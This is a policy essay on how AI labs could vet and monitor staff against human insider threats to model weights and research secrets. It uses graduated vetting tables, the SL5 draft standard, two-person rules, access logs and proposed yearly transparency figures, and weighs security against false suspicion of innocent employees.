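Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's staff. It told a newspaper that it used strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Before its shares began trading in November, it said in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a California building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

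Some of these details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Anthropic's filing is better evidence, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, and the warning about false identities describes something that has already happened.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit, but that experience alone does not protect innocent staff. Agents who specialized in counterintelligence spent years pursuing Brian Kelley, who was innocent.

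None of the three companies appears to publish how many employees it has investigated, how many it has cleared, or how long that took. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme is catching insider threats or mostly investigating innocent people.

### Checks that depend on access

Graduated vetting means checking people more thoroughly the more harm their access would allow. The US government already grades jobs by the damage their holders could do, and investigates applicants accordingly. Companies that handle export-controlled technology use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and on what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

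Companies write these plans mainly to manage foreign employees' access. An AI lab should apply the same tiers to its American staff, because a plan that covered only foreigners would have missed the American spies Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter system. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights.

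For ordinary staff, Just Security proposes checking little more than immigration status and whether the person appears on government lists of restricted people. Thiergart and colleagues propose that everyone complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for American security clearances. Even at the lowest level, the lab would also run periodic criminal-record checks, audit accounts, and rescreen each person every 18 months.

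The lighter approach seems better for this group. Questionnaires from 5,000 people would give the lab a file of their debts, relatives and past troubles, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The answers would also reveal many unusual but innocent details about people who could do little damage.

People who use unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons have more dangerous access. Just Security recommends reviewing their foreign contacts and financial ties. The SL5 draft requires staff at the third level to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Staff at the fourth level must also give notice of travel, and the lab interviews them and their references.

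A lab should most closely vet the few people who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards. Just Security proposes adapting the government's clearance guidelines and using a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. At the draft's fifth level, the lab would closely monitor how these people use the protected systems, rescreen them every 13 months, and restrict what they do after leaving.

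The government may help AI labs vet staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days (by October 3). It says the partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, so this help is optional for both the agencies and the companies.

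### Testing 200 people instead of 5,000

Graduated vetting greatly reduces the number of innocent people under suspicion. Suppose only 200 of the imaginary lab's 5,000 staff can move model weights, and one of its two malicious insiders is among them. The lab uses the same test as before, which catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people.

| | Test all 5,000 | Test only the 200 |
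|---|---|---|
| Insiders tested | 2 | 1 |
| Insiders flagged, on average | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Innocent people flagged, on average | 250 | 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 0.6% | 7% |

A security office could examine about 11 people carefully and discreetly, but not 250. Even so, more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

The rise from 0.6% to 7% depends on the assumption that insiders are more common among the 200 than in the rest of the lab. If they were spread evenly, the smaller group would contain 0.08 insiders on average. The test would still flag only about ten innocent people, but the chance that a flagged person was guilty would stay at 0.6%. Some concentration is reasonable to expect because foreign services try to recruit people with valuable access, but nobody has measured it at an AI lab.

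### What the smaller test misses

The test has a one-in-five chance of missing the insider among the 200, and it doesn't cover the one among the other 4,800. The second insider may be able to do great harm without accessing the weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, contrasts a leading model's weights, a file of probably several terabytes, with "algorithmic secrets", the private insights that companies use to design and train models. One of these secrets may fit in a single sentence, and researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer to the next.

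A lab can keep its model weights on a few secured servers, but RAND, a policy research organization, points out that the lab cannot centralize research insights this way. Vetting everyone who knows a valuable research idea might mean vetting most of the research staff, which would again produce many false positives.

The list of 200 also goes out of date. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically gain more access than their jobs gave them. The lab therefore needs to check people when their access grows and to withdraw access they no longer use.

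Some thefts involve no employee of the lab. Toner describes an attacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to send Anthropic's models over 16 million queries, apparently to train their own models on the answers (distillation).

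A lab may blame an insider for something an outsider did. If a rival's model starts to behave like the lab's own, the rival may have trained it on the outputs of the lab's public product, a technique called distillation. Investigators should look for signs of hacking and distillation before they draw up a list of employees to investigate. They should also consider whether the rival made the same discovery independently. Toner thinks Chinese AI researchers are innovative and that it would be a mistake to assume their progress comes only from theft.

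### How access limits protect innocent staff

Someone who cannot reach a file cannot easily steal it, and investigators have little reason to suspect them if it disappears. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends simple access limits, such as letting only people in certain roles start or change a training run and keeping everyone else out of areas with sensitive data.

Suppose someone copies the weights in a known week, and reliable records show that only ten of the 200 custodians could have accessed them that week. The other 190 need never hear of the inquiry. If the ten were equally likely suspects, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 against one of them would mean a 64% chance of guilt, compared with 7% if all 200 were equally likely suspects.

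That figure is right only if the culprit must be one of the ten. It falls to 46% if there is a 50% chance that the thief used a route the records do not cover. In the Wen Ho Lee case, investigators had a short list because they had not looked in enough places. A lab's list should be short because no one else had access, which the lab can test by paying specialists to try to get around the controls.

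Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, at least one of them a top-level custodian. They would also require two people to be present at all times in rooms where staff can reach the protected systems. A lone insider would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague, and an honest employee who came under suspicion would have a witness.

The rule fails if the second person approves requests out of habit. An insider could then copy the weights with a colleague's approval on record, and the colleague would look like an accomplice. To prevent this, the approval screen should show what is being copied and where it is going, and the system should record what the second person saw. The federal guidance that the SL5 draft builds on also suggests rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder.

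The draft would also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It does not set a figure, but at 10 gigabytes a day, copying a five-terabyte model would take 500 days. Such a limit would slow down an insider who had passed every background check, without putting anyone under suspicion.

Good records can clear people as well as incriminate them. In other industries, companies log who opened which file. Just Security argues that AI labs should also log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, since the answers can contain controlled information. Such a log could show that an employee under suspicion had received nothing sensitive. It might also contain questions about an illness or how to report the company to a regulator, so investigators should need an outside reviewer's approval to search one person's history.

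*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's staff found the recording device, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan entered the conference room without authorization. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable rule but needed to enforce it at the door. A lock that opens only for authorized badges is cheaper and much less intrusive than investigating every employee's background.

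### Costs in speed and openness

The strictest controls would slow research considerably. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. Staff would have to test each program and sign it cryptographically before running it there. They could experiment more freely on other parts of the network, but the whole network would be cut off from the internet. They would also have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train one model at several distant sites.

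Some safety research would suffer too. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, needs direct access to the weights, so it would fall under the tightest rules.

The two-person rule needs many staff, because keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees. Visitors and the lab's own fourth-level staff would also need a top-level escort throughout. In the imaginary lab, rescreening 4,800 people every 18 months and 200 every 13 months would take nearly 3,400 checks a year. If 1% of those checks wrongly raised a concern, about 34 innocent people would come under suspicion each year.

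Closed buildings and restricted meetings also stop researchers from learning what other teams are doing. A colleague who might have noticed a flaw in an experiment, or a danger in a new model, may never hear about the work. This harm is hard to measure because it comes from conversations that did not take place.

These burdens are easier to justify for model weights than for ideas, because few people need to copy the weights, but most researchers need to discuss ideas to do their jobs. A lab could reasonably impose the two-person rule and the limit on data transfers now, and leave most research discussions open to research staff.

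Export rules also burden some foreign employees. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay off the controlled work until officials decide. Just Security suggests limiting these restrictions to a few roles. For example, a Chinese researcher might have to avoid tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model but could still use the model for other work.

### Government or company as judge

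An intelligence agency may know things that no private investigator can find out, such as whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues write that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether any lab could meet their standard without government help. A company's interests may also distort its judgment. It might overlook warning signs about a star researcher, or treat a critic as a security risk.

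However, a lab in a dispute with the government might hesitate to let it decide which of the lab's engineers can work. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The government approved 219 people to work for the company on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The warning is not evidence that officials have taken such actions. But the White House memorandum that offers help with vetting also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

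Officials can also make honest mistakes, as the Energy Department and the FBI did with Wen Ho Lee. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an employee could not use it to challenge a wrong answer.

It is probably best for agencies to supply specific facts, which the employee can respond to, and for the lab to decide who gets access. If an agency will give only a recommendation without reasons, the lab might reasonably follow it for the few people who could copy the model weights, and offer anyone it excludes other work at the same pay.

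### Continuous monitoring or periodic checks

Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining. This pattern may be partly misleading, because people who joined with hostile intentions could be better at avoiding detection. But it suggests that checks at hiring are not enough. Anthropic's filing describes both the danger of planted agents and the danger of employees who turn later. Checking identity documents can expose an applicant using a false name, but it can't predict whether a genuine employee will come under pressure two years later.

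Periodic screenings leave long gaps. If an employee becomes disloyal at a random moment between two screenings 13 months apart, the next screening is on average six and a half months away. The FBI analyst Leandro Aragoncillo took 101 documents in about half that time, three and a half months.

Continuous monitoring fills the gaps, but its daily false positives accumulate, and it tends to flag behaviour that has many possible causes. According to the federal guidance quoted in the SL5 draft, disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. Both are also common among people who are overworked, badly managed or worried about safety. A security office that suspended access on these grounds would remove some of its most useful critics.

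A lab can resolve much of this dispute by monitoring its most valuable files continuously and checking its people only from time to time. Few innocent employees copy model weights to an unknown machine, so an immediate alert is worth the trouble. Debts and foreign contacts change slowly and usually have innocent explanations, so an annual review is enough. Martin and Mercer caution that many established personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, so a lab that introduces this system should measure how well it works.

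### Secrecy, disclosure and what labs could publish

A lab can publish its rules, the kinds of monitoring it uses and the rights of people under investigation, while keeping its alert thresholds secret. Employees cannot follow rules they have never seen, and the risk of detection deters only people who know about it. Security staff have good reason to keep the thresholds secret, because an insider who knows that an alert sounds after 100 downloads can stay below that number.

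Government involvement could make vetting criteria harder to disclose. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports that the White House plans to keep secret its framework for examining AI models before release. If agencies treated staff vetting the same way, an engineer could lose access under criteria that nobody outside the government had read.

Labs may also weaken their commitments quietly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online forum post, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic dropped a promise of strong protection against insiders from its safety policy without openly acknowledging the change. Yearly figures would make it easier to notice cuts to a lab's programme.

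| Yearly figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries opened, and what prompted each | Whether cases start from known losses, software alerts or colleagues' reports | A low number may reflect good security or little effort |
| People cleared, confirmed as insiders, or left unresolved | How often suspicion is correct | A lab may call a case unresolved to avoid admitting a mistake |
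| Median and longest time to clearance | How long innocent people wait | A median alone would hide a case like Kelley's |
| People who lost access during an inquiry, and for how long | How much the inquiries disrupt careers | Some people may lose access informally |
| Share of practice thefts detected | How many real insiders the lab may be missing | Volunteers may be easier to catch than spies |

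Suppose a lab reported 40 inquiries in a year, with 30 people cleared, two confirmed as insiders and eight cases unresolved. About 6% of the resolved inquiries would have found an insider. Since insiders are rare, a rate this low would be acceptable if the inquiries were quick and discreet. A rate of 90% would be more worrying. The lab might be opening inquiries only when it was almost certain, and so missing most insiders, or it might be finding innocent people guilty.

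The detection rate in practice thefts would help show whether a lab was failing to catch malicious insiders. Someone independent would have to reread the files to find out whether the lab was blaming innocent people. Toner describes an arrangement in which an auditor works on a company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, to examine sensitive information about AI models. The same auditor could read a sample of closed inquiries, including those that ended in dismissal, and publish an opinion without naming anyone.

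If a lab announced that it had one inquiry open, the suspect and their colleagues might guess who it was about. Publishing its figures once a year, counting only closed cases and replacing very small numbers with "fewer than five" would reduce that risk.

Labs would also have to agree on what counts as an inquiry. If two labs used the same methods, one that counted every log an analyst read might report 180 inquiries a year, while one that counted only cases with a named suspect might report three.
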